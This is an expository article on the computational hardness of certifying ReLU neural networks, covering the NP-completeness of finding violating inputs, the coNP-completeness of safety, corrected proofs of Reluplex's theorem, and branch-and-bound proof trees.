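# The computational hardness of certifying that a neural network is safe on all inputs

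## What does it mean to certify a network on all inputs?

To certify a trained neural network is to prove that it meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set. The branch of computer science concerned with such proofs is called neural network verification. The usual alternative is testing, which means running the network on many inputs and checking the outputs. Testing can expose errors, but it can't rule them out on untried inputs, and the sets of interest usually contain infinitely many inputs. Verification instead uses the network's weights to analyze the whole set at once.

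Complexity theory addresses how fast the computing time must grow with the size of the network. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe a verifier of the same name for a common type of network, which they used to prove properties of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They also argue that the underlying problem is NP-complete, which roughly means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Since 2020, research groups have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

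### Networks, input sets and properties

The basic theorems concern ReLU networks. Each hidden neuron in such a network takes the numbers coming out of the previous layer, forms a weighted sum plus a constant (the bias), and passes on the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

z = w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ + b, output ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A hidden layer is a layer of these neurons, and depth here counts only hidden layers. The output layer computes weighted sums without taking the max. The network therefore computes a piecewise linear function f, which means that the input space is divided into regions with flat sides, and on each region f is a linear function plus a constant. The weights are rational numbers, so that a network has a definite size in bits.

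Even tiny networks can be hard to read. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives a network with three hidden neurons that computes the maximum of two numbers exactly, as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). It then gives a second network of the same shape with untidy weights. This one outputs 3.049 on (3, 2) and 9.026 on (4, 9), so it seems to compute the maximum with a small error. But on (0, 1000) it outputs 997.27, which is 2.73 too low.

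A precise requirement specifies a set X of inputs and a set Y of allowed outputs. In the standard setting, X is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, and Y is defined by linear inequalities on the outputs. A universal property of a network f is the statement that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) uses this form throughout its survey of verification methods.

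The usual example is robustness around an image x⁰ that the network assigns to class c. For a tolerance ε, X is the box of all images in which every pixel differs from the original by at most ε, and Y requires the score of c to exceed the score of every other class. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels and ten classes, X is defined by 1,568 inequalities and Y by nine. If the property holds, the network assigns every image in the box to c, but c may still be the wrong class. Bollig points out that it is extremely hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need the network. Certification covers only the properties people can formalise, which often leave out much of what they want from the network.

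Control systems give properties with a more direct physical meaning. The aircraft system that Katz and colleagues studied, ACAS Xu, had a prototype in which 45 small networks replaced a lookup table of over 2 GB. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for possible advisories, and the lowest score wins. One of the properties concerns a distant and much slower intruder:

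if distance ≥ 55,947.691 ft, own speed ≥ 1,145 ft/s and intruder speed ≤ 60 ft/s, then the score of "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500.

Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues did not consider this enough for the networks, because no finite number of encounters can rule out faulty behaviour somewhere in a continuous range of inputs.

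### Two opposite questions

One can ask about a property in two ways. The violation problem asks whether some input breaks it:

∃x ∈ X: f(x) ∉ Y.

Such an x is a counterexample. The safety problem asks whether the property holds throughout:

∀x ∈ X: f(x) ∈ Y.

The two questions always have opposite answers, because some x in X has f(x) outside Y exactly when not every x in X has f(x) inside Y. So any algorithm that answers one question also answers the other after swapping yes and no, with no further computation.

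Verifiers nearly always search for an input that violates the property, a task often called the reachability problem. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) defines it as the question of whether some input satisfies an input specification while the network's output satisfies an output specification. For certification, the output specification has to describe the bad outputs. For example, *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) writes the robustness query as a search for an input that lands in the region where the decision is wrong. The specification files in VNN-COMP also describe counterexamples, so the desired answer is "unsatisfiable", which means that no counterexample exists.

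For robustness, the bad region has several pieces, one for each rival class, because an input is misclassified if any rival scores at least as high as the correct class. With ten classes there are nine violation questions, and the network is robust on the box only if the answer to all nine is no.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider the network

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

with one input, one hidden layer and two hidden neurons. It computes the absolute value |x|. Let X be the interval [−1, 1] and let the property be f(x) ≤ 1.

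Suppose a tester runs the network at −1, −0.9, −0.8 and so on up to 1. All 21 outputs are at most 1. Now take a second network, with three more hidden neurons:

g(x) = f(x) + 20·[ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.55) + ReLU(x − 0.6)].

The bracket is 0 everywhere except between 0.5 and 0.6, where it forms a triangular spike. So g agrees with f at all 21 test points, but g(0.55) = 1.55, which breaks the property. The test results are the same for a safe network and an unsafe one, so they can't prove that f is safe. A finer grid doesn't help, because a narrower spike fits between its points.

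If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so f(x) = x, which is at most 1 on the interval. If x < 0, then f(x) = −x, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every point of [−1, 1], so the property holds.

What made this work is that each case fixed which neurons were switched on. A ReLU neuron is active on an input if its weighted sum z is above 0, and inactive otherwise. The activation pattern of an input records the state of every neuron. Two neurons allow four conceivable patterns:

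| First neuron, ReLU(x) | Second neuron, ReLU(−x) | Where in [−1, 1] | f(x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| active | inactive | 0 < x ≤ 1 | x |
| inactive | active | −1 ≤ x < 0 | −x |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0 | 0 |
| active | active | nowhere | – |

Once the pattern is fixed, every max disappears and only linear equations and inequalities remain. Checking whether such a system has a solution is a linear program, a fact Sälzer and Lange use in their proofs. Fast algorithms exist for linear programs, so a single pattern is easy to check. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, and for the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, that number has 91 digits.

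This upper limit is often very loose. For example, the last row of the table never occurs. A neuron needs a case split only if it is unstable, meaning active on some inputs in X and inactive on others. On [−1, 1] both neurons of f are unstable. On [0.2, 1] the first is always active and the second always inactive, so a single linear program is enough. If k neurons are unstable, there are at most 2ᵏ patterns to consider, and shrinking the input set never increases k. This is one reason robustness in a small box can be much easier to prove than a property of a large region.

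### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A sound verifier never declares an unsafe network safe. A complete verifier is sound and, given enough time, decides every instance. One complete but slow method is to solve a linear program for every activation pattern.

Reluplex is complete in principle, but on the ACAS Xu property above it ran out of time for 4 of the 45 networks. It proved the property for the other 41 with about 1.5 million case splits in total, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰.

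An incomplete certifier is sound and usually fast, but it may fail to certify a network that is safe. For example, each neuron in the absolute-value network outputs a value between 0 and 1 when x is in [−1, 1]. Adding the two ranges proves f(x) ≤ 2 with almost no computation. It does not prove f(x) ≤ 1, because the addition ignores the fact that the two neurons are never active together, so the certifier must return "unknown" for that bound. A program that only searches for counterexamples can show that a network is unsafe, but finding none does not certify that the network is safe.

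These definitions and the complexity theorems for ReLU networks assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks and many verifiers use rounded floating-point numbers. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation does not guarantee soundness for this reason. Rounding also affects how counterexamples are judged. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier rounds of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample could in principle both count as correct on the same instance. The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. A counterexample whose output meets the specification only within 0.0001 incurs no penalty but can't overturn another tool's proof.

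### P, NP and coNP

Complexity theory deals with decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions posed for infinitely many instances. An instance of the violation problem consists of a network, an input set and an output condition, and its size n is the number of bits needed to write them down. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below a fixed power of n, such as n³. Linear programming is in P. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps does not run in polynomial time, since its running time doubles whenever n grows by one.

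The standard example of a problem that seems to lie outside P is 3-SAT. Its instances are Boolean formulas in which every clause joins three literals with "or", a literal being a variable or its negation, and "and" joins the clauses. Sälzer and Lange use this one as an illustration:

(X₀ ∨ X₁ ∨ X₁) ∧ (¬X₀ ∨ X₁ ∨ ¬X₂) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃).

The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true. Here, setting X₁ and X₂ to true works, whatever the values of X₀ and X₃. Checking a given assignment is fast, but finding one that works may take a long search, since k variables have 2ᵏ assignments.

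That gap between finding and checking defines NP. A certificate is data that lets a checker confirm an answer without searching for it, and it is short if its length is polynomial in the size of the instance. A problem is in NP if every yes-instance has a short certificate that a checker can confirm in polynomial time, and no certificate passes the check for a no-instance. (NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial", and it includes every problem in P.) A problem is in coNP if its no-instances have such certificates instead. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is in coNP, because a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no. Nobody knows a form of short certificate that works for every unsatisfiable formula.

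A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for B would give a fast algorithm for A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Theorists have known since the early 1970s that 3-SAT is NP-complete. Because reductions chain together, reducing 3-SAT to a new problem is enough to show that the new problem is NP-hard. Katz and colleagues did this for the violation problem by translating a formula into a network and a specification that some input meets if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

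Hardness and completeness are defined for coNP as they are for NP, and negating an NP-complete problem gives a coNP-complete one. The violation problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the safety problem is coNP-complete. If P and NP differ, as most theorists believe but nobody has proved, no polynomial-time algorithm solves all instances of either problem.

### Which problem is NP-complete?

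Papers often say that "verification" is NP-complete when they mean the violation problem. This usage goes back at least to *Reluplex*, which describes verifying properties as NP-complete in the heading of its proof, although the claim under that heading is about whether some input satisfies a specification. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) uses the same wording for robustness. *Hyperlyve* (2026), a paper on stability certificates for ReLU networks, makes the same loose statement a few lines before proving that its own "for all x" problem is coNP-complete.

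Other work distinguishes the two problems. For networks with one input and at most four neurons per hidden layer, *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) lists deciding whether the output is 0 for some x in [0, 1] as NP-complete, and deciding whether it is at least ½ for every x in [0, 1] as coNP-complete. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) derives a general rule for properties that concern inputs and not changes to the weights. A property of a ReLU network that begins with a single "there exists" is in NP, and one that begins with a single "for all" is in coNP. The meaning of a claim that verification is NP-complete therefore depends on which quantifier the property uses.

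The slip does not affect claims about running time, since the two problems are equally hard to solve, but it does affect claims about proofs. Read literally, "safety is NP-complete" implies that every safe network has a short proof of its safety that can be checked quickly. That would be true only if NP and coNP were the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt.

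## Why is finding a violating input NP-complete?

To prove that the violation problem is NP-complete, we must show that it is in NP and reduce 3-SAT to it. Katz and colleagues claimed to do both in 2017, in an appendix to their Reluplex paper. The theorem is true, but each part of their proof had a gap, which Sälzer and Lange identified and fixed in 2021. The corrected proof is short enough to give in full.

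### One bit per neuron

Suppose that a network with N hidden neurons has a counterexample. A certificate for this can consist of just N bits, which record the counterexample's activation pattern. Given the bits, a checker can write down constraints for every neuron. For a neuron with weighted sum z and output v, they are

active: z ≥ 0 and v = z

inactive: z ≤ 0 and v = 0.

The checker then adds the inequalities for the input set, the weighted sums of the output layer and the inequalities for the bad outputs. The pattern has removed every max, so linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether the system has a solution.

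The problem is in NP because the checker accepts some string of bits exactly when a counterexample exists. Any solution of the system includes values for the inputs, and running the network on those inputs reproduces the rest of the solution, including the bad output. Conversely, any counterexample x gives a solution to the system for its own activation pattern. (A weighted sum of exactly 0 fits both cases, but the output is 0 either way.)

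Sälzer and Lange gave this proof in 2021. The only hard part is choosing the bits. If a family of networks never has more than k ReLU neurons, for some fixed k, then trying all 2ᵏ patterns takes polynomial time, however many inputs and purely linear neurons the networks have. Bollig gives the extreme case, in which there are no ReLU neurons and a single linear program settles the question. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), the journal version of Sälzer and Lange's paper, extends the argument to any activation function made of finitely many linear pieces. The certificate then specifies which piece each neuron uses.

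One can also leave the choice of bits to a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each neuron, write z = v − s with v ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0, and add a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, with

v ≤ M(1 − δ) and s ≤ Mδ,

where M is a constant at least as large as any value that z or −z can take. Setting δ = 0 forces s = 0, so that v = z and the neuron is active. Setting δ = 1 forces v = 0. Sälzer and Lange point out that this route needs such an M for every neuron, and in general only a bounded input set guarantees one. The proof with guessed bits works for unbounded input sets too.

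### Why not guess the input itself?

Katz and colleagues used a more obvious certificate, the counterexample itself. The checker runs the network on it and looks at the output. This takes polynomial time in the length of the counterexample, but a certificate must also be short, and an input made of real numbers may not be. The number √2 has no finite decimal expansion, and even a fraction may have more digits than the checker has time to read. Katz and colleagues did not bound the number of digits.

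Such a bound doesn't hold for every kind of network. If neurons could square a number, a chain of L squarings starting from 2 would produce 2 to the power 2ᴸ, which has 2ᴸ + 1 binary digits. If violating a property required an input coordinate to equal this number, any counterexample would be exponentially longer than the description of the network. If it required x² = 2, there would be no rational counterexample.

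ReLU networks can't do this, because they are piecewise linear. For example, if each of a network's L layers doubles its input and an output of 1 counts as bad, the only counterexample is x = 2⁻ᴸ. Writing it down takes about L binary digits, no more than describing the network does. Sälzer and Lange derive the general bound from the proof with guessed bits. Fixing the activation pattern of a counterexample turns the constraints into a linear program with rational coefficients. By a standard theorem, if such a program has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. Roughly, this is because a corner of the feasible region solves a set of linear equations, and solving linear equations with short coefficients gives fractions with moderately many digits.

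So every unsafe network has at least one short counterexample, though it may also have long ones. The certificate that Katz and colleagues chose therefore works. In 2021 Sälzer and Lange wrote that they knew of no argument for this, but the journal version of their paper, published a year later, gives one as a corollary.

### Turning a formula into a network

The other half of the proof starts from a 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses and builds a network for it. The network has one input xᵢ for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For the moment, assume that no other input values can occur. Katz and colleagues assemble the network from small pieces that they call gadgets:

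NOT: 1 − x

OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

AND: y = y₁ + … + yₘ, together with the output condition y = m.

Each clause has an OR gadget whose inputs q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of the clause's three literals. If all three are 0, the ReLU neuron outputs 1 and the gadget outputs 0. If at least one is 1, the neuron's weighted sum is 0 or less, so the neuron outputs 0 and the gadget outputs 1. The AND gadget adds the clause outputs, so y is the number of true clauses. If we define y = m as the bad output, a violating input is the same as a satisfying assignment.

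Here is a satisfiable formula with two clauses:

(X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ X₃).

The clause outputs simplify to y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) and y₂ = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1).

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | y₁ | y₂ | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The input (1, 0, 0) produces y = 2, and setting X₁ to true and the other two variables to false satisfies the formula.

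The input (1, 1, 0) shows why the OR gadget needs its ReLU. NOT and AND are linear, and without the ReLU each clause would output its number of true literals. On this input, the first clause has two true literals and the second has none. The total would be 2, the same as if each clause had one true literal, even though the second clause is unsatisfied. The ReLU prevents this by capping each clause's contribution at 1.

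### What goes wrong between 0 and 1

Real networks accept fractions, and no list of linear inequalities can exclude them, because if x = 0 and x = 1 both satisfy a linear inequality, so does every point between them. The construction therefore fails as it stands. If every input is ½, each literal has the value ½ whether or not it contains a negation, the three literals of a clause add up to 1.5, and every OR gadget outputs 1. The network's count of true clauses is then m for every formula.

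An unsatisfiable formula makes the failure concrete. With two clauses one has to repeat a literal:

(X ∨ X ∨ X) ∧ (¬X ∨ ¬X ∨ ¬X).

The clauses x and ¬x can't both be true, but their outputs, y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − 3x) and y₂ = 1 − ReLU(3x − 2), both equal 1 whenever x lies between ⅓ and ⅔.

Sälzer and Lange repair the reduction with a further gadget for each input:

b(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ = |x − ½| − ½.

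Its graph is a V whose lowest point is −½, at x = ½, and it is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The output condition now demands y = m and also b(xᵢ) = 0 for every i. For the unsatisfiable formula, no input meets both demands:

| x | y₁ | y₂ | y | b(x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ⅓ | 1 | 1 | 2 | −⅓ |
| ½ | 1 | 1 | 2 | −½ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The table shows only four points, and the activation patterns cover all other inputs. To get y = 2, both OR neurons must be inactive, so ⅓ ≤ x ≤ ⅔. In the V-shaped gadget, one linear piece applies for x ≤ ½ and is zero only at x = 0. The other applies for x ≥ ½ and is zero only at x = 1. Neither 0 nor 1 lies between ⅓ and ⅔, so every pattern gives a linear system with no solution.

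For the satisfiable formula, (1, 0, 0) is still a violating input, since all three gadgets output 0 there. The formula's network has eight ReLU neurons: two for the clauses and two for each of the three variables. The certificate for this violation therefore has eight bits, one per neuron. The activation pattern of (1, 0, 0) forces x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0, so the linear program recovers the satisfying assignment exactly.

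In general the network needs 2n + m ReLU neurons with small weights, and a program can construct it in polynomial time, which completes the reduction. The published version also contains neurons that pass on their weighted sum unchanged, but the hardness result does not depend on them. Sälzer and Lange replace each one with a pair of ReLU neurons, using z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), and show that even one hidden layer is enough for NP-hardness.

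### How the original proof failed

Katz and colleagues knew that fractions were a problem, and their proof has a gadget for it too. For a small number ε it computes

g(x) = ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε),

and the output condition demands that g(x) lie between 0 and ε. Katz and colleagues call it "straightforward to show" that this forces x to within ε of 0 or 1. It doesn't. For ε = 0.1, the value of g falls from 0.1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 0.1, stays at 0 until x = 0.9, and climbs back to 0.1 at x = 1. Every x in [0, 1] meets the condition. Sälzer and Lange give x = 2ε as their example, where g is 0. The input with ½ in every coordinate also gets through, so the construction as printed finds a violation for every formula, satisfiable or not.

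While Sälzer and Lange's 2021 paper was being published, Katz and colleagues released an extended version of their own paper with a different repair. It keeps the gadget but raises the lower limit, so that the output must lie between ε/2 and ε. For ε = 0.1, this allows only inputs from 0 to 0.05 and from 0.95 to 1. A true literal can now be as low as 0.95, so the condition that y equals m is relaxed to y ≥ m(1 − ε/2). With two clauses, the threshold is 1.9. If one clause is false, y is at most 1 + 3 · 0.05 = 1.15, well below the threshold. The repair works in general for ε below 2/(m + 3). Sälzer and Lange's gadget is simpler, but it allows counterexamples only at exact points. The other repair allows small ranges around those points, so it also shows that the hardness doesn't depend on requiring exact input values.

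Sälzer and Lange note that the extended paper's argument for membership in NP still lacks the bound on the length of the input. They also criticise a separate hardness proof by Ruan and colleagues, which represents truth values by the sign of a number. Two numbers with the same sign can end up with different signs when the same amount is added to both. For example, −3 and −1 are both negative, but adding 2 to each gives −1 and 1.

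None of this undermined the theorem, and Sälzer and Lange saw "no reason to doubt the NP-completeness claim". The membership proof lacked a lemma about linear programs, and the hardness proof had a wrong constant in a condition. But the reduction in the 2017 appendix fails on every unsatisfiable formula. Bollig's lecture notes use the repaired gadget, so they are a safer place to read the proof.

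### From violations to safety

The safety problem is the complement of the violation problem, so it is coNP-complete. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its network is safe, and every unsafe network has the short certificate described above. Bollig proves this more generally for any statement that no values of the variables satisfy a given combination of linear inequalities and ReLU networks.

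The proofs above don't quite cover the properties that people usually want to verify. These properties require an output to stay within certain limits, such as a score of at most 1,500. A counterexample must exceed a limit, which is a strict inequality, but the output conditions in the proofs use only ≤, ≥ and =. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) faced the same problem in *Revisiting Differential Verification* when they studied whether two classifiers always choose the same class, because a disagreement means that one score is strictly lower than another. They adapted the earlier proofs to show that the violation problem with strict inequalities is NP-complete, and concluded that proving this kind of agreement is coNP-complete.

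One can also adapt the construction directly. Restrict the inputs to the interval [0, 1] and combine all the outputs into a single one:

s(x) = y₁ + … + yₘ + 3·[b(x₁) + … + b(xₙ)].

On [0, 1], b(xᵢ) is minus the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1, so the second part of the sum penalizes fractional values. If an assignment satisfies the formula, then s = m at that input. Now suppose the formula is unsatisfiable. For any input x, rounding each coordinate to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives an assignment that makes some clause false, so all three of that clause's literals are 0 after rounding. Before rounding, each of these literals equaled the distance its variable moved, so the clause contributes at most the sum of the three distances. The penalty is three times the total distance over all coordinates, so it cancels at least that contribution. The other m − 1 clauses contribute at most 1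 each, so s(x) ≤ m − 1.

The property "s(x) ≤ m − ½ for every x in the box" therefore holds if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable. In the two examples, the limit is 1.5. For the satisfiable formula, s exceeds it at (1, 0, 0), where s = 2, and for the unsatisfiable formula, s is never above 1. So the safety problem is coNP-hard even when the inputs form a box and the property is a single upper limit on one output.

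### What this means for a verifier's running time

Because 3-SAT reduces to finding a violating input, a complete verifier that always ran in polynomial time could also be used to solve scheduling, packing and circuit-design problems quickly. No one has found fast general algorithms for those problems in decades of trying, so we should expect every complete verifier to be slow on some instances.

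Checking every activation pattern can be very slow. With 60 unstable neurons there can be 2⁶⁰ patterns, and a computer that checked a million of them per second would need about 36,500 years. A computer twice as fast could handle only one more neuron in the same time. Katz and colleagues report that in practice, when they and others encoded each ReLU as a plain choice between two cases, solvers went through the cases one by one, and the approach worked only for very small networks. They expected their own algorithm to perform poorly in the worst case too, although in their experiments it could ignore many of the ReLUs.

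If P ≠ NP, the theorem rules out every polynomial bound on the time needed to find a violating input. It doesn't prove that the time must grow exponentially, because P ≠ NP alone leaves open a bound such as n^(log n). Ruling out such a bound takes a stronger assumption about 3-SAT, but nobody has found a complete verifier that achieves one.

A verifier can run in polynomial time if it may sometimes answer "unknown". If P ≠ NP and its definite answers are always correct, it must answer "unknown" on infinitely many instances. If there were only finitely many, adding a table of their correct answers would produce a polynomial-time verifier that decides every instance.

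## Why is failure easier to prove than safety?

A tester who finds a violating input can prove the failure by handing it over. Anyone with the weights can run the network on that input and look at the output. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, so the check takes about 13,000 multiplications, whether the tester found the input by luck or after a year of searching. (Some richer properties lack even this. One of Wurm's examples is a backdoor trigger that has to work on every input, so no single run can confirm it.)

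One input on which a network fails is enough to prove that it is unsafe. A developer who claims that the network is safe on all inputs needs another kind of proof, which may have to be extremely long for some networks.

### Some safe networks may have no short proof

A proof system for safety is a polynomial-time checker that takes a safety claim and a proposed proof, which can be any string. It accepts at least one string for every true claim and none for a false claim. If NP and coNP differ, no proof system has polynomial-length proofs for every safe network.

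Suppose some proof system had a short proof of safety for every safe network. These proofs would be certificates for the yes-instances of the safety problem, which would put the problem in NP. But the safety problem is coNP-complete, so every problem in coNP reduces to it and would also be in NP. Swapping yes and no answers would then put every NP problem in coNP, so the two classes would be equal. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that a general method for producing polynomial-size safety proofs would settle the open problem of whether NP equals coNP.

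The result concerns infinite collections of networks. Any single safe network has a one-line proof in a system that takes its safety as an axiom. But for any fixed proof system and any polynomial, infinitely many safe networks have no proof within that polynomial length. The argument also covers only written proofs that a deterministic program checks. Interactive protocols, in which the checker asks the prover random questions, can avoid the limit in principle, but the known general ones may require exponential work from the prover.

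If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm decides every safety question, but every safe network might still have a short proof of safety that is hard to find. If NP ≠ coNP, some safe networks have no short proof at all. This is the stronger assumption, since it implies P ≠ NP and nobody knows whether the converse holds. More computing time may help a developer find a short proof, but only if one exists.

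### Refuting linear inequalities

For purely linear systems, there is no such asymmetry. Consider

x − y ≤ 1

2x − 2y ≥ 3.

Doubling the first inequality gives 2x − 2y ≤ 2, which contradicts the second. The multipliers 2 and 1 are a complete proof that the system has no solution, and checking them takes a few multiplications and additions.

Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers always exist. Write the inequalities as aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, where aᵢ is the list of coefficients in the i-th one. If the system has no solution, there are non-negative numbers λᵢ such that

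λ₁a₁ + … + λₘaₘ = 0 and λ₁b₁ + … + λₘbₘ < 0.

Adding the inequalities with these weights cancels every variable and leaves the false statement that 0 is at most some negative number. In the example, the second inequality becomes −2x + 2y ≤ −3, and the weighted sum is 0 ≤ −1.

The multipliers can be short fractions, for the same reason that counterexamples can be short. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that a checker can test them in time linear in the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. So every linear system has a short certificate, either a solution or a list of multipliers proving that none exists. Safety proofs for ReLU networks get long because they may need many such lists, one for each case.

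### Branch and bound as a proof

Many complete verifiers use branch and bound, which can be read as a proof by contradiction. The verifier assumes that a counterexample exists. It replaces each unstable neuron, with weighted sum z and output v, by linear inequalities that hold in both of its states, such as v ≥ 0 and v ≥ z. If these inequalities contradict the bad output, the proof is finished. Otherwise the verifier picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive, and repeats the process on each.

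*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes the same procedure in terms of bounds. The verifier computes a lower bound on the safety margin for each case and stops splitting a case once its bound is positive.

The record of the search is a tree. Each inner node is a split, and each leaf is one of the resulting cases. A list of Farkas multipliers proves that a leaf's linear inequalities contradict each other. The leaves together cover all inputs, so if every leaf is contradictory, no counterexample exists.

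Isac and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one neuron in each of two hidden layers:

v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), v₂ = ReLU(−2v₁), output y = v₂.

The inputs satisfy 2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, and an output between 0.25 and 0.5 counts as bad. Their proof tree has three leaves:

| Case | Contradiction |
| --- | --- |
| first neuron inactive | x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, but x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2 − 1 = 1 |
| first active, second inactive | y = 0, but y ≥ 0.25 |
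| both active | −2(x₁ − x₂) ≥ 0, but −2(x₁ − x₂) ≤ −2 |

Two neurons allow four patterns, but the first leaf settles two of them at once. A verifier can avoid splitting in this example by first bounding each neuron's weighted sum. Since x₁ − x₂ is at least 1 on the whole input set, the first neuron is always active. The second neuron's weighted sum is then at most −2, so it is always inactive and y is always 0. This step is called bound tightening, and verifiers use it heavily because it reduces the number of splits.

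### How large the tree can grow

With k unstable neurons, the tree needs at most 2ᵏ leaves. How close it comes to that number can depend heavily on the order of the splits. Take a network that computes the largest of d inputs step by step, with

u₁ = x₁, u₂ = x₂ + ReLU(u₁ − x₂), u₃ = x₃ + ReLU(u₂ − x₃), and so on.

Let the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and let an output of 1.2 or more count as bad. All d − 1 of these neurons are unstable. Suppose the verifier splits the last one first. If it is inactive, the output equals the last input, which is at most 1, so this case is finished. If it is active, the output equals the result of the previous step, and the verifier splits the neuron before it. The finished tree has d leaves. But if the verifier starts with the first neuron and bounds each neuron separately, it can't finish any case until it reaches the last one, and the tree has 2ᵈ⁻¹ leaves.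 For 31 inputs, that is about a billion leaves instead of 31. This is why so much work goes into choosing splits. *Learning to Split* (2025), for example, uses reinforcement learning to guide the choice.

Better inequalities can also avoid splits. The inequality ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂ holds whether the neuron is active or not, and it gives u₂ ≤ 1. Repeating the step proves the bound for any number of inputs. This works because the inequality relates the neuron's output to x₂ as well as to the neuron's own weighted sum. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, use this example to show what such inequalities can do. They also count 2ᵈ⁻¹ cases for ordinary branch and bound on a maximum network. That count is not a lower bound on the length of a safety proof, because their version of branch and bound has to guarantee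 exact bounds and so keeps splitting until every neuron is stable.

If NP ≠ coNP, some safe networks need trees of more than polynomial size, however the verifier splits, because trees with Farkas multipliers at their leaves form a proof system for safety. The verification literature doesn't seem to contain an unconditional lower bound that covers all such trees, but a standard example from integer programming can be adapted to give one for trees whose leaves use only inequalities about one neuron at a time.

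Suppose a network has n inputs, where n is odd, and the inputs each lie between 0 and 1 and add up to n/2. Each input x feeds a copy of the V-shaped gadget from the NP-hardness proof, which outputs 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. An output is bad if all n gadgets output 0. That would require every input to be 0 or 1, so their sum would be a whole number. Since n/2 is not a whole number, the network is safe.

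Branch and bound takes very long to establish this. Before any split, the tightest upper limits on a gadget's two neurons are

ReLU(½ − x) ≤ (1 − x)/2 and ReLU(x − ½) ≤ x/2.

The gadget adds its two neurons and subtracts ½. Since the two limits add up to ½, these inequalities allow the gadget to output 0 for every x between 0 and 1. Splitting one of its neurons forces x to be 0 in one case and 1 in the other, but inputs the verifier hasn't split can take fractional values that bring the total to n/2. This becomes impossible only when at least (n − 1)/2 inputs have been forced to the same value, even if the verifier tightens the bounds on individual neurons after every split. So each path to a leaf fixes at least (n − 1)/2 inputs, except for some that end early because of a redundant second split on the same gadget, and those only add leaves. The tree therefore has at least 2^((n−1)/2) leaves.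 For n = 101, the network has 202 neurons and every such tree has more than 10¹⁵ leaves.

This bound doesn't depend on any assumption about NP and coNP, but it applies to only one style of proof. The remark about whole numbers, which uses a different style, shows in one sentence that the same network is safe.

### Verifiers that write down their proofs

A verifier normally reports only its verdict. If the verdict is "safe", the user has to trust a complicated program that may have bugs and usually works with rounded numbers. In 2022, Isac and colleagues extended Marabou, a verifier by several of the researchers behind Reluplex, to also produce a proof when its verdict is "safe". Their version builds the proof tree during the search and stores a vector of Farkas multipliers at each leaf where the bounds don't already make the contradiction obvious.

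A separate program then checks the tree without doing any searching. It confirms that the root matches the network and the property, that each split covers both states of a neuron, and that the multipliers at each leaf produce a contradiction. It also checks the lemmas, which are tighter bounds that the verifier derived during verification. For instance, if a neuron's output is at most 5, its weighted sum is at most 5 too.

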